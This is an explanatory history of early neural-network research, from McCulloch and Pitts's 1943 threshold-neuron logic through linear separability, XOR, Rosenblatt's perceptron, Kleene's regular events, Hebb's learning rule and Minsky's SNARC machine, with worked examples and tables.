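# Early neural networks: McCulloch and Pitts, Rosenblatt's perceptron, and the claim that machines can learn patterns from examples

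## What it means for a network to learn to tell patterns apart

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that send signals to one another over connections of differing strength. The early history of these networks runs from the 1940s to the end of the 1960s. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) showed how networks of idealised neurons can compute logical functions. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a network whose connections change with experience, so that it learns to respond differently to squares and circles.

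Sorting pictures in this way, by assigning each one to one of a set of classes, is called pattern discrimination. The picture falls on a retina, which in this field means a grid of light-sensitive points, each either lit or dark, so the machine receives it as a list of ones and zeros. If a square moves halfway across the grid, a person still sees the same square, but the new list may share hardly any ones with the old. A circle drawn where the square used to be shares far more. Comparing pictures point by point with a stored example will therefore often give the wrong answer.

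One way to build such a machine is to write the rule by hand. A programmer works out what distinguishes squares, such as four corners joined by straight edges, and writes the steps that check for it. Symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, grew out of this approach. The other way is to train the machine. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes training as choosing a representative sample of inputs paired with the desired outputs, and using a procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections when the network's output is wrong. Nobody has to specify what distinguishes squares. Abraham (2002), in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, notes that such a network needs no explicit logical description of the desired behaviour, because the pattern of connections holds that description implicitly.

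People still pick and label the examples, lay out the wiring and choose the procedure for adjusting the connections. In the learning experiments that Rosenblatt analysed first, the experimenter forces the correct response for every picture in the series while the network's connections change.

### The neuron of about 1940

The units in these networks come from physiology. Pietzsch, in *Speed read*, recounts that Charles Sherrington concluded from his studies of animal reflexes that each nerve cell somehow adds up the excitatory and inhibitory signals it receives and turns them into one outgoing signal. Edgar Adrian, who shared the 1932 Nobel Prize with Sherrington, had worked out what form that signal takes. In *The Activity of the Nerve Fibres*, Adrian (1932) describes how he and Yngve Zotterman cut down a frog's muscle until it held a single sense organ, stretched it, and recorded the impulses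 in the one nerve fibre that served it. The impulses were always the same size, but a stronger stretch made them come faster, from about 10 a second up to 50 or more.

Under the all-or-none law, a neuron fires completely or not at all. McCulloch and Pitts opened their paper by summarizing what else physiologists then believed. Neurons meet at junctions called synapses. Each neuron has a threshold, a level that incoming excitation must pass before the neuron fires, and in every known case this took more than one synapse. Several impulses had to arrive at neighbouring synapses within a quarter of a millisecond, and the neuron then fired after a synaptic delay of more than half a millisecond. Other synapses were inhibitory and could stop a neuron from firing. Direct evidence of inhibition was recent; Bullock, in *Neural Integration at the Mesoscopic Level*, dates the first to David Lloyd's demonstration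 in 1941.

Bullock, a graduate student at Berkeley in 1936, remembers that physiologists of the time thought the all-or-none impulse was the only electrical activity that mattered. But Bernard Katz in 1937 and Alan Hodgkin in 1938 found small graded responses in nerve fibres, below the level of a full impulse, though some colleagues refused for years to believe them. Adrian's recordings also showed that the rate of firing carries information about the strength of a stimulus, which a unit that is only on or off at a given moment leaves out. So the on-off neuron, though a respectable idea in 1940, was already a simplification of the known evidence.

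### The threshold unit

Strip the neuron down to addition and a threshold, and what remains is the threshold unit. It has inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, each 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is not. Each input has a weight, a number saying how strongly that input counts and in which direction. Positive weights excite and negative weights inhibit. With the threshold written θ (theta), the unit fires if

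w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ

and otherwise stays silent. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the sum must exceed the threshold, while Rosenblatt let it equal the threshold. Nothing hangs on the difference, since the sum can take only finitely many values and a slight shift of θ converts one convention into the other. A real difference lies in the treatment of inhibition. In the 1943 nets one active inhibitory synapse vetoes firing outright, whereas enough excitation can outweigh a negative weight.

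Suppose a unit has three inputs, with weights 2, 1 and −1, and a threshold of 2. If all three inputs are on, the sum is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 and the unit fires. If only the second input is off, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the unit does not fire. If the second and third are both off, the sum is 2 and the unit fires, because the third input is no longer inhibiting it.

Training a unit like this means changing its weights, and usually its threshold, until it fires for one class and not the other. The error-correction rule, which Rosenblatt and others studied in the early 1960s, changes them only after the unit gives a wrong answer. No rule can succeed unless some choice of weights and threshold separates the two classes.

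### What one unit can and cannot separate

With two inputs, each combination of input values can be drawn as a corner of a square on graph paper: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = θ describes a straight line across the paper, and the unit fires for points on the line or on one side of it. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of weights and threshold makes the unit fire for every point in one class and none in the other. Reed and Marks (1999) give the general definition in *Neural Smithing*. With three inputs the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, with the two classes still required to lie on opposite sides.

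The logical functions OR and AND pass the test. A unit computing OR should fire when at least one input is on, and a unit computing AND only when both are. If both inputs have a weight of 1, their sum is the number of inputs that are on, so a threshold of 1 produces OR and a threshold of 2 produces AND. A unit computing exclusive-or, or XOR, should fire when exactly one input is on.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | OR (θ = 1) | AND (θ = 2) | XOR (wanted) |
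|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | silent | silent | silent |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | fires | silent | fires |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | fires | silent | fires |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | fires | fires | silent |

No weights and threshold will produce the last column. Suppose some did. Each row of the table would then impose a condition:

1. Both inputs off, unit silent: 0 < θ
2. Only the first on, unit fires: w₁ ≥ θ
3. Only the second on, unit fires: w₂ ≥ θ
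4. Both on, unit silent: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive by condition 1, 2θ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts condition 4. The four conditions cannot all hold, so no single threshold unit can compute XOR.

A single unit cannot compute XOR because an input with a positive weight pushes the unit towards firing whatever the other input is. XOR needs the second input to push towards firing when the first is off and away from it when the first is on, and one fixed weight cannot do both. A single unit can compute all sixteen possible functions of two on-off inputs except XOR and its exact opposite. Since no set of weights would work for XOR, a better training procedure or more examples would not help.

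### Remembering and generalising

Even if suitable weights exist and training finds them, a perfect score on the training set, the examples used to adjust the machine, may show very little about what it has learned. A list of the pictures with their labels would score just as well. The machine has to be judged on a test set, which contains new pictures from the same classes, none of them used in training. Classifying these correctly is called generalisation.

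In 1958 Rosenblatt distinguished remembering examples from generalising to new ones by imagining two experiments. Both begin with a learning series, during which the perceptron's connections change, and the experimenter then freezes the connections. In the first, the experimenter shows the same pictures again in exactly the same positions. Rosenblatt wrote P_r for the probability that the perceptron favours the correct response over a given alternative. In the second, the experimenter shows a new series from the same classes, at new random positions and possibly at different sizes or angles. The probability of a correct preference is then P_g, the probability of correct generalisation.

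He then considered a perceptron shown 1,000 pictures of randomly scattered points, with the first 500 arbitrarily assigned to one response and the other 500 to another. The perceptron can learn many of these assignments, so P_r can rise above chance. On new pictures, P_g stays at 0.5 however long the training, because the labels don't depend on anything in the pictures. For real classes, such as squares and circles, Rosenblatt's equations show P_g rising towards the same limit as P_r. In that limit, it no longer matters whether the perceptron has been shown a particular picture before. These calculations described an idealised network and left open how well a physical machine would do.

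Even with sensible classes, the examples alone do not determine how to classify a new picture. Suppose a retina has three points and the intended class is "at least two points lit". The training set contains five of the eight possible pictures, namely all dark, only the first lit, only the second lit, the first two lit, and all three lit. A unit with weights 1, 1, 1 and threshold 2 classifies all five correctly, and so does a unit with weights 1, 1, 0 and threshold 2, which ignores the third point. On the three pictures held back, the first unit gets all three right, but the second gets only one right because it misses both pictures in which the third point is one of two lit.

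With a retina of realistic size, any training set leaves out nearly all the possible pictures. A grid of 20 by 20 points, the size used in the machine that Rosenblatt's team later built, allows 2⁴⁰⁰ different pictures, a number with 121 digits. A network generalises well only if pictures that people put in the same class are also similar by the network's measure of similarity. Rosenblatt likewise held that similarity depends on how the perceiving system is built, and his simplest perceptron grouped pictures by the areas they had in common rather than by their outlines.

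### What "single-layer" counts

The simplest perceptron has three stages. Sensory points on the retina connect to association units, or A-units. Each A-unit receives input from randomly chosen points and fires when its excitation, less any inhibition, reaches a threshold. The A-units in turn connect to response units, whose activity is the machine's answer. The network can be called three-layer, counting rows of units, or two-layer, counting sets of connections. Learning changes only how strongly the A-units drive the response units, and the random wiring from the retina to the A-units stays fixed. The perceptron is therefore single-layer in the sense that it has one trainable layer. A multilayer network, in the same sense, has more than one set of connections that learning changes.

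The distinction matters because a fixed middle stage can let a network perform a task that a single unit can't. For example, a network with a single trainable layer can compute XOR if it has three fixed A-units between the inputs and the response unit. The first A-unit fires when x₁ is on, the second when x₂ is on, and the third only when both are on. The response unit has weights of 1, 1 and −2 on these A-units and a threshold of 1. When one input is on, the sum is 1 and the response unit fires. When both are on, the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and when both are off it is also 0, so the response unit doesn't fire in either case.

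Reed and Marks state that a single-layer perceptron can correctly classify only linearly separable data. This is true of the signals that reach the trainable layer, which in a perceptron with A-units are the A-units' firings. Classes that no line divides on the retina may be separable in those firings, depending on which A-units the machine has. The third A-unit above needed input from two points at once, and the number of points an A-unit must take input from later became a measure of how hard a task is. In principle, a machine could have a separate A-unit for every possible picture, each firing for that picture alone, and any classification would then be separable. But a 20 by 20 grid would require 2⁴⁰⁰ units, and training on one picture would not affect the answer to any other, so the machine could memorise its examples but not generalise from them.

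### The people and the question

Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) was a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist who wanted to explain the mind through the logic of nerve cells. Walter Pitts (1923–1969) studied logic with Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and never took a degree. Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, reports that by McCulloch's account Pitts did the difficult technical work in their joint paper. Frank Rosenblatt, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, made the central claim in this history, that a network wired largely at random could learn to recognise classes of patterns from examples. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology became his best-known critic. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert set out the criticism as mathematics in *Perceptrons* (1969), which calls its subject "the simplest learning machines". Olazaran describes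 a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened some twenty years later. What the press, the funders and rival researchers made of Rosenblatt's claim did not always match how well the measurements and proofs of the time supported it.

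## 1943: McCulloch and Pitts describe neurons as logic

As a medical student in the mid-1920s, Warren McCulloch looked for the basic units of thought. He imagined a smallest possible mental event, which he named a "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and it happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence amounted to a proposition about that cause. Combinations of psychons would amount to more complicated propositions. In 1929 it occurred to him that the all-or-none impulses of nerve cells might be psychons, with excitation and inhibition acting as logical operations. Piccinini cautions that the only record of this early work is McCulloch's later reminiscences.

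Loops gave McCulloch the most trouble. If neuron A excites neuron B and B excites A, an impulse in A seems to be one of its own causes, and he had no notation that made sense of this. He still hadn't solved the problem when he moved to the University of Illinois in Chicago in 1941. At the University of Chicago, Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist born in Ukraine, was running a group that wanted to do for biology what mathematical physics had done for physics. Abraham retells a story in which the chairman of physiology found Rashevsky at a desk with a pencil and asked where his apparatus was. Rashevsky asked what apparatus he meant and said he was a mathematical biologist.

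Rashevsky and his colleagues Alston Householder and Herbert Landahl had been writing equations for networks of nerve fibres since the 1930s. They treated excitation and inhibition as continuous quantities and used differential equations to model conditioned reflexes, the discrimination of intensities and the perception of visual patterns. The mathematical study of neural networks therefore predates 1943, although many accounts start there. According to Piccinini, the 1943 paper was new in using logic, and Alan Turing's mathematical notion of computation, to explain what such networks do.

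Walter Pitts already belonged to Rashevsky's group. He had taken over from Householder the problem of predicting a given network's activity, and had added the reverse problem of finding a network that produces a given pattern of activity. To simplify the mathematics, he assumed that a signal takes the same time to cross every connection. Abraham writes that the medical student Jerome Lettvin introduced him to McCulloch early in 1942, but Kay (2001), in *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, places their meeting in Rashevsky's seminar in 1941. Pitts, still in his teens, soon moved in with McCulloch's family, and the two worked on the theory late into the night.

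McCulloch and Pitts solved the problem of loops by assigning a time to every impulse. An impulse in neuron A at moment 3 causes one in neuron B at moment 4, which causes another in A at moment 5, so no impulse causes itself. The paper came out in December 1943 in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, which Rashevsky had founded.

### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts reduced the physiology of their time to five assumptions:

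1. A neuron fires completely or not at all.
2. To fire, a neuron needs a fixed number of active synapses within a very short period. The number does not depend on what the neuron did before or on where the synapses sit.
3. The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
4. If any inhibitory synapse on a neuron is active, the neuron cannot fire at that moment.
5. The structure of the net does not change with time.

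The third assumption gives the whole net a common clock whose unit of time is a single synaptic delay. Under the firing rule as the logician Stephen Kleene (1951) states it in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, a neuron with threshold h fires at moment t if at least h of the excitatory endings on it, and none of the inhibitory ones, belong to neurons that fired at moment t − 1. Input neurons have no endings on them and fire according to conditions outside the net. The rule contains no adjustable weights, but one neuron may place several endings on another, which has the same effect as a positive whole-number weight.

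McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons don't follow all of these rules. A neuron's excitability rises and falls after it fires, and inhibition might only raise the threshold instead of vetoing the impulse. They proved a series of theorems showing that nets built on several rival assumptions can do the same things, though perhaps at different speeds. Theorem IV covers inhibition. Suppose neuron 4 normally fires when either neuron 2 or neuron 3 fires, but an impulse from neuron 1 raises its threshold by one, so that it fires only if 2 and 3 fire together. This is the threshold unit with a weight of −1 on neuron 1. A net in which inhibition is an outright veto can produce the same pattern of responses, but it needs extra neurons and responds one moment later. Conversely, a net in which inhibition only raises the threshold can imitate a veto if the inhibiting neuron has so many endings that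 no amount of excitation can outweigh them.

### From nets to formulas and back

Write N₁(t) for "neuron 1 fires at moment t", and read the equals sign as "if and only if". McCulloch and Pitts drew four small nets and gave each a formula:

- Delay: N₂(t) = N₁(t−1)
- Or: N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or N₂(t−1)
- And: N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) and N₂(t−1)
- And-not: N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) and not N₂(t−1)

Every neuron in these drawings needs two active excitatory endings to fire. In the "or" net, each input neuron has two endings on neuron 3 and can fire it alone. In the "and" net, each input neuron has only one, so both must fire for neuron 3 to fire.

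Theorem I shows that for any neuron in a net without loops, other than an input neuron, a logical expression can describe exactly which earlier inputs make it fire. Under the firing rule, a neuron fires when, one moment earlier, none of the neurons that inhibit it fired and enough of those that excite it did. This condition is a formula, and each neuron in it that is not an input can be replaced with its own formula, which refers to one moment earlier still. Because the net has no loops, repeating this step eventually leaves only input neurons in the formula.

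Theorem II is the converse. A net without loops can compute any expression built from the four operations, because one can join the four small nets in the same order as the expression joins the operations. Each stage adds a delay, so the answer may arrive some moments late. There is always more than one such net, and the theorem does not identify the smallest.

Kleene gave a more systematic construction and showed that the delay never has to exceed two moments. With two input neurons watched over three moments, there are six places where an impulse may or may not occur, and so 2⁶ = 64 possible histories. A net can be made to respond only to chosen histories by giving each its own neuron, which fires for that history alone, and connecting these neurons to a final "or" neuron. Delay neurons hold back the earlier impulses so that all the signals arrive together.

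The method is general but wasteful. One of Kleene's examples covers 40 of the 64 histories and would take 40 such neurons, although a short formula with two alternatives describes it completely and leads to a much smaller net. Some neurons may also need an enormous number of endings. Kleene calculated that a net in which no neuron has more than a hundred excitatory endings can replace a neuron with a million, but it adds two moments of delay and requires a great many more neurons.

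The two theorems guarantee that some net can tell squares from circles, since each picture that counts as a square can have its own neuron. Somebody still has to supply the list of those pictures, or a rule that replaces it. The theorems show how to turn a complete description of the task into a wiring diagram, but not how to get that description from a few hundred example pictures.

### Silence in, silence out

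Theorem III places only one limit on the statements a net without loops can compute. A statement may combine claims about which inputs fired at which moments in any way, using "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it must be false when none of those inputs fired. Every neuron in these nets needs some excitation to fire, so, as Kleene put it, the net can pass firing along but cannot originate it.

A plain "not" is therefore impossible in such a net. A neuron can fire because neuron 2 fired and neuron 1 did not, but it cannot fire just because neuron 1 was silent. Kleene got around this by letting a neuron's silence represent the event in such cases. Adding an input neuron that fires at every moment would remove the restriction altogether. The threshold units of later work do not have this restriction, because their thresholds can be zero or negative.

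XOR, which no single threshold unit can compute, satisfies the condition, because it should be silent when both inputs are silent. Three neurons are enough:

- N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) and not N₂(t−1)
- N₄(t) = N₂(t−1) and not N₁(t−1)
- N₅(t) = N₃(t−1) or N₄(t−1)

If only neuron 1 fires at moment 1, neuron 3 fires at moment 2 and neuron 5 at moment 3. If only neuron 2 fires, the signal reaches neuron 5 through neuron 4. If both fire, neuron 1 keeps neuron 4 from firing and neuron 2 keeps neuron 3 from firing, so neuron 5 stays silent. The opposite function, which responds when the inputs agree, fails the condition of Theorem III because it would have to respond when both inputs are silent.

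XOR became the standard example of what a single unit cannot do, but the techniques of 1943 were enough to build a network that computes it. The network works because a person has decided what neurons 3 and 4 should detect. The paper does not address how a machine might find such intermediate detectors by itself.

### A cold touch that feels hot

McCulloch and Pitts illustrated their method with an illusion. Hold a cold object to the skin for a moment and take it away, and the person feels heat. Leave it there longer and the person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. The skin has separate receptors for heat and for cold. Let neuron 1 be the heat receptor and neuron 2 the cold receptor, and let the firing of neurons 3 and 4 stand for the sensations of heat and cold. The authors wrote the requirements as

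N₃(t) = N₁(t−1) or [N₂(t−3) and not N₂(t−2)]

N₄(t) = N₂(t−2) and N₂(t−1)

In words, a person feels cold if the cold receptor fired at two successive moments. A person feels heat if the heat receptor fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then immediately stopped.

The net has two more neurons, a and b. Neuron a fires one moment after the cold receptor does. Neuron b fires when a has just fired and the cold receptor has not, which happens when the cold has just stopped. Neuron 4 fires when a and the cold receptor fire together, and neuron 3 fires when either b or the heat receptor has fired. The table shows when each neuron fires if the touch lasts one moment and if it lasts three.

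| Neuron | Touch lasting one moment | Touch lasting three moments |
|---|---|---|
| Cold receptor (2) | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Delay (a) | 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Cold just stopped (b) | 3 | 5 |
| Sensation of cold (4) | never | 3, 4 |
| Sensation of heat (3) | 4 | 6 |

After the brief touch, the cold receptor's single impulse makes neuron a fire at moment 2. The receptor is silent by then, so neuron b fires at moment 3 and the heat neuron at moment 4. The cold neuron never receives the two signals it needs at the same time. During the longer touch, neuron a and the receptor are both active at moments 2 and 3, so the person feels cold at moments 3 and 4. While the receptor keeps firing, it prevents neuron b from firing.

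The last entry in the table reveals a small flaw in the formula. When the longer touch ends, b fires after all, and the net produces one impulse of heat at moment 6, where McCulloch and Pitts describe only cold. To fix this, the heat neuron should respond only if the cold receptor was also silent at t−4, just before the impulse. The error doesn't affect the theorems, and it can be found by hand because the hypothesis about nerves is stated exactly.

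McCulloch and Pitts did not present this net as the real mechanism, and they noted that other assumptions about the receptors would give other nets with the same result. They drew from it a view of knowledge in which the match between a sensation and the outside world depends on the wiring between them. No one can work backwards from a net's activity to its causes, because an "or" neuron fires the same way whichever input set it off.

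McCulloch and Pitts then went much further, claiming that the activity of a single neuron is the smallest possible psychic event, which they called a psychon, and that the basic relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic. Piccinini objects that they had simplified neurons until their firing could be matched with propositions, and that this match does not show that an impulse in a real brain has a proposition as its content.

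### Learning without a learning rule

The networks in the 1943 paper do not learn, although many readers credit it with the idea of a network that does. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that when a net learns, activities that once occurred together have altered it permanently, so that a stimulus that used to be too weak is now enough. But their fifth assumption rules out any such alteration. They raised learning as a difficulty for their logic and aimed to show that the logic holds despite it.

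The simplest case they considered is an ending that cannot at first excite the next neuron. If it is ever active at a moment when that neuron fires, it turns into an ordinary synapse and can excite the neuron from then on. Theorem VII is the claim that a net with changeable synapses of this kind can always give way to a net with fixed synapses and loops. The example in McCulloch and Pitts has the formula

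N₃(t) = N₂(t−1) or [N₁(t−1) and, at some earlier moment x, N₁(x) and N₂(x)]

Neuron 2 can always fire neuron 3, but neuron 1 can do so only if neurons 1 and 2 have fired together before.

One extra neuron, M, is enough to satisfy this formula. Let every neuron need two active excitatory endings, as in the small nets above. Neuron 3 receives two endings from neuron 2, one from neuron 1 and one from M. Neuron M receives one ending from neuron 1, one from neuron 2 and two from itself. The circuit then works like this:

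1. At moment 1, neuron 1 fires alone. Neuron 3 has one active ending and stays silent, and so does M.
2. At moment 3, neurons 1 and 2 fire together. At moment 4 neuron 3 fires, as it would have for neuron 2 alone. M also fires at moment 4, because it had two active endings.
3. M now excites itself, so it fires at moments 5, 6, 7 and so on without end.
4. At moment 8, neuron 1 again fires alone. With the ending from M, neuron 3 now has two active endings, and it fires at moment 9.

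No connection in the circuit has changed, although neuron 3 appears to have learned to respond to neuron 1, much as a dog in a conditioning experiment learns to respond to a bell. The circuit was capable of both behaviours from the start, and a circulating impulse switched it from one to the other.

McCulloch and Pitts insisted that this equivalence did not explain how learning happens. They regarded real learning as a lasting change that can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A memory held as an impulse going round a loop would vanish the first time the impulse stopped, so by their own description the brain must learn in some other way. The equivalence mattered to them because it meant that learning could not invalidate their conclusions about nets and logic.

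The theorem gives no procedure for learning a class from examples, as the circuit shows. Its designer has to decide beforehand which pairs of neurons may become associated and build a loop for each. One coincidence opens the connection permanently, whether or not the association is useful, and nothing corrects a mistake. To learn to separate squares from circles, a net needs a rule for setting many connections from labelled pictures. In principle, a large enough net with loops could imitate a machine that follows such a rule, so long as the machine's weights stay within fixed limits, but someone would first have to invent the rule. Pitts published a mathematical theory of learning and conditioning in 1943, in which he worked out what each trial contributes, but Piccinini notes that he did not formulate it in terms of neural mechanisms.

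In 1943, McCulloch and Pitts described all-or-none threshold units with fixed wiring, fixed thresholds and inhibitory inputs that could each stop a unit from firing. Rosenblatt's perceptron, which dates from 1957 and 1958, kept the threshold unit and added connections that change with experience, so it is a mistake to credit McCulloch and Pitts with inventing the perceptron, as people often do. Other steps came in between, including a 1947 paper by Pitts and McCulloch on recognising shapes and Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal about how synapses change.

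### Loops, memory and Turing machines

The activity of a net without loops depends only on a fixed stretch of the recent past. A loop removes that limit. In one of Kleene's examples, an input neuron excites neuron M, which also excites itself. If M starts out silent, it begins firing the moment after the input first fires and never stops, so its firing means "the input has fired at some time". In a second example, M fires only if both it and the input fired the moment before. If M starts out firing, it continues until the input first fails to fire and then stays silent permanently, so its firing means "the input has never failed to fire".

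Both examples depend on how the net starts. If the past had no beginning, M in the first net might have been firing forever without any impulse from the input. Kleene therefore gave his nets a first moment and a definite starting state. The hardest part of McCulloch and Pitts's paper is their fully general treatment of loops. They conceded that lack of space had made the argument very sketchy. Kleene found it obscure and developed his own theory. According to Piccinini, he also found an apparent counterexample to one of their results.

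A short paragraph on computation near the end of this part has had an outsized influence. In 1936 Turing had described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, and had argued that such machines can carry out any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. McCulloch and Pitts remarked that their nets, given a tape and the means to read and write on it, could compute exactly the numbers a Turing machine can. Without the tape, nets with loops could compute some of these numbers but not all. They called this "easily shown" and gave no proof.

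Piccinini points out that McCulloch and Pitts proved no result about what their nets compute, and that they themselves said the nets alone are weaker than Turing machines. Many accounts nevertheless say they proved that the nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. McCulloch helped spread this error. He wrote in a 1948 letter that the paper shows such nets can compute any computable number, and neuroscientists were repeating the claim in 2000. Kay also describes the paragraph as pointing to an equivalence with Turing machines, but the equivalence holds only for nets with a tape.

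The nets are weaker than Turing machines because a net of n neurons, each either firing or not, can be in at most 2ⁿ states. Suppose a net must report whether an unbroken run of impulses was followed by a silence of exactly the same length. If it is tested on runs of every length from 1 to 2ⁿ + 1, there are more runs than states, so at least two runs of different lengths must leave it in the same state. It will then give the same answer for both runs when the silence that follows matches only one of them, and one of those answers will be wrong. A larger net fails in the same way on longer runs. A Turing machine avoids the problem by keeping the count on its tape.

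### Who used the paper

Mathematicians and engineers were the first to take up McCulloch and Pitts's work. In the autumn of 1943, Pitts went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work with the mathematician Norbert Wiener. By Kay's account, Wiener saw at once what the work could mean for computing and told John von Neumann about it. In his 1945 draft design for an electronic computer called the EDVAC, von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's notation and credited them for it. He compared the machine's arithmetic, control and memory units to the associative neurons of the nervous system, and its input and output to the sensory and motor neurons. McCulloch and Pitts's method for assembling nets without loops became part of what engineers call logic design, and their small nets for "and" and "or" correspond to the logic gates in a digital computer.

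In a 1951 working paper, published as a chapter in 1956, Kleene asked which patterns of input a net with loops can respond to. He found that they are the patterns one can build from single firings through choice, succession and repetition, and he called them regular events. This answer founded a branch of the theory of computation. He also defined a more general machine, the finite automaton, whose parts may have any finite number of states instead of only two, and showed that it can do no more than the nets can.

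The 1943 paper contributed to both digital computers and neural networks through its on-off unit, which engineers could use as a circuit element and which Rosenblatt could make trainable. Olshausen and Hillar, in *The Genesis of Modern Computing and AI*, call the paper the common origin of the two fields, which slightly overstates its role in both. As Abraham points out, Claude Shannon had shown independently in 1938 that propositional logic describes electrical switching circuits, so computer designers had another route to the same technique. Rashevsky's group also had a mathematics of neural networks before McCulloch began working with Pitts.

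Biologists paid little attention to the paper, although McCulloch and Pitts had written much of it for them. Lettvin recalled that neurobiologists ignored the theory entirely, though he would have expected any theory, however strange, to stir a field that had none. A likely reason, according to Piccinini, is that it made no predictions physiologists could test and explained none of their measurements. Kleene admired the paper but thought it implausible that an organism would rely on the firing of a single neuron for important information. He also pointed out that the theory does not allow for the errors real neurons make. McCulloch and Pitts later did laboratory work on the nervous system themselves, but made no direct use of their calculus in it.

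## 1947 to 1957: from fixed wiring to networks that change

The methods of 1943 allowed a network to have a separate neuron for every picture of a square, but such a network would soon run out of neurons. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch (1947) looked for a design that needed fewer. They used "universal" to mean what the many appearances of one figure have in common, whether the figure is a chord played in different keys or a square seen at different sizes.

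Their first method is averaging. Take the picture, apply every shift or change of size that ought to make no difference, measure each resulting version in the same way, and average the measurements. If φ is the picture, T is one of the N transformations and f is the measurement, the average is

a = (1/N) × Σ f(Tφ)

where the sum runs over all N transformations. A shifted copy of the picture gives the same value of a. One shift followed by another is itself a shift on the list, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order.

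In a ring of four points, a pattern shifted past the last point reappears at the first. Let f be 1 if the first two points are both lit and 0 otherwise. Two neighbouring lit points have four versions, 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1001. Since f is 1 only for the first, its average, a, is 1/4 whichever version the net receives. For two lit points opposite each other, 1010 or 0101, f is always 0, so a is 0. The average distinguishes the two figures wherever they appear. An f that checks only whether the first point is lit averages 1/2 for both figures, so it can't distinguish them. Pitts and McCulloch therefore required a family of measurements to describe a figure completely.

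The most direct net for this has a separate sheet of neurons for each transformation, and each sheet has its own measuring circuits. Pitts and McCulloch thought this would take too many neurons to be plausible. They therefore set the thresholds on the sheets slightly too high and added fibres that supply the missing excitation to one sheet at a time. One set of measuring circuits can then process the sheets in turn, while a final layer accumulates the results. This net needs fewer neurons but more time. They suggested that the brain's alpha rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the cortex, activates the sheets in turn.

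Their second method brings every picture to a standard position. They proposed that the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, computes the centre of brightness in the visual field and drives the eye muscles until the gaze rests on it. A square that appears off to one side then ends up in the middle. As evidence they cited Julia Apter's experiments on cats. When Apter applied strychnine to a single point of the colliculus and flashed a diffuse light, the cat's eyes turned to nearly the same place in the visual field that normally sends signals to that point.

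Neither mechanism learns, because the designer decides which transformations to ignore and what to measure. Pitts and McCulloch did write that genes can fix only the statistical order of a nervous system, and that "original chaos must reign over nets that learn". Learning would then build order "according to a law of use", but they did not specify the law.

### Hebb's rule and the IBM tests

Donald Hebb, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, proposed a law for how connections between brain cells change in his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*. He suggested that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, some growth or chemical change makes the first more effective at firing the second. For threshold units, this means that the weight from one unit to another rises when the first helps to fire the second. Hebb expected cells that were often active together to link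 up into "cell assemblies", each corresponding to an elementary idea or percept.

Hebb's rule omits much that a builder would need. It gives no size for the change, no upper limit, and no way for a weight to fall. Suppose a square and a circle share a third of their lit points, and an experimenter forces one response for squares and another for circles. The shared points gain weight towards one response with each square and towards the other with each circle. If weights only rise, almost any picture may eventually trigger both responses. The rule also doesn't depend on whether a response was right, so it strengthens mistakes as well as correct responses.

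According to Milner (1957), Hebb tried to use only known or highly probable properties of neurons, found these were not enough, and had to add ad hoc mechanisms. Milner's revision of the theory added inhibition. In *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962), Rosenblatt considered Hebb's theory too loosely defined to test rigorously. He read it as a description of what a satisfactory model might eventually look like.

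At IBM, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) tested Hebb's theory in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain* by simulating nets of neurons on an IBM 704 computer. They drew on Milner's ideas as well as Hebb's. Cell assemblies formed in a net that began unorganised, and they grew and broke up into parts. The simulation also produced a plausible mechanism for short-term memory, but the assemblies did not yet behave as the theory required. Rosenblatt gave this result little weight as a test of Hebb's theory, because the programmers had to supply so much of the detail missing from it. A success would have been open to the same objection. Forming assemblies also does not show that a net can learn to give the right answers to labelled pictures.

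### Minsky's forty knobs

Marvin Minsky had built a learning network in hardware five years earlier. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, Minsky dates the idea to about 1949, when he was a student at Harvard. The psychologist George Miller got him a few thousand dollars for it, and in the summer of 1951 Minsky built the machine with Dean Edmonds, a physics student who was good at electronics. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator. It had 40 units and was about the size of a grand piano.

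In Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, an interview recorded in 2011, Minsky explains how a unit worked. A volume knob set the probability, from zero to one, that an incoming signal would get through. If it did, a capacitor held a charge that drained away over a few seconds. When the machine did something its operators liked, they pressed a button, and a motor pulled a chain that ran past all 40 knobs. A magnetic clutch connected a knob to the chain only if that unit's capacitor still held a charge. The chain therefore turned the knobs of the units that had just fired, and it turned those of the most recent ones furthest. The capacitors served as short-term memory and the knobs as long-term memory. Minsky and Edmonds wired the units together at random on a plugboard.

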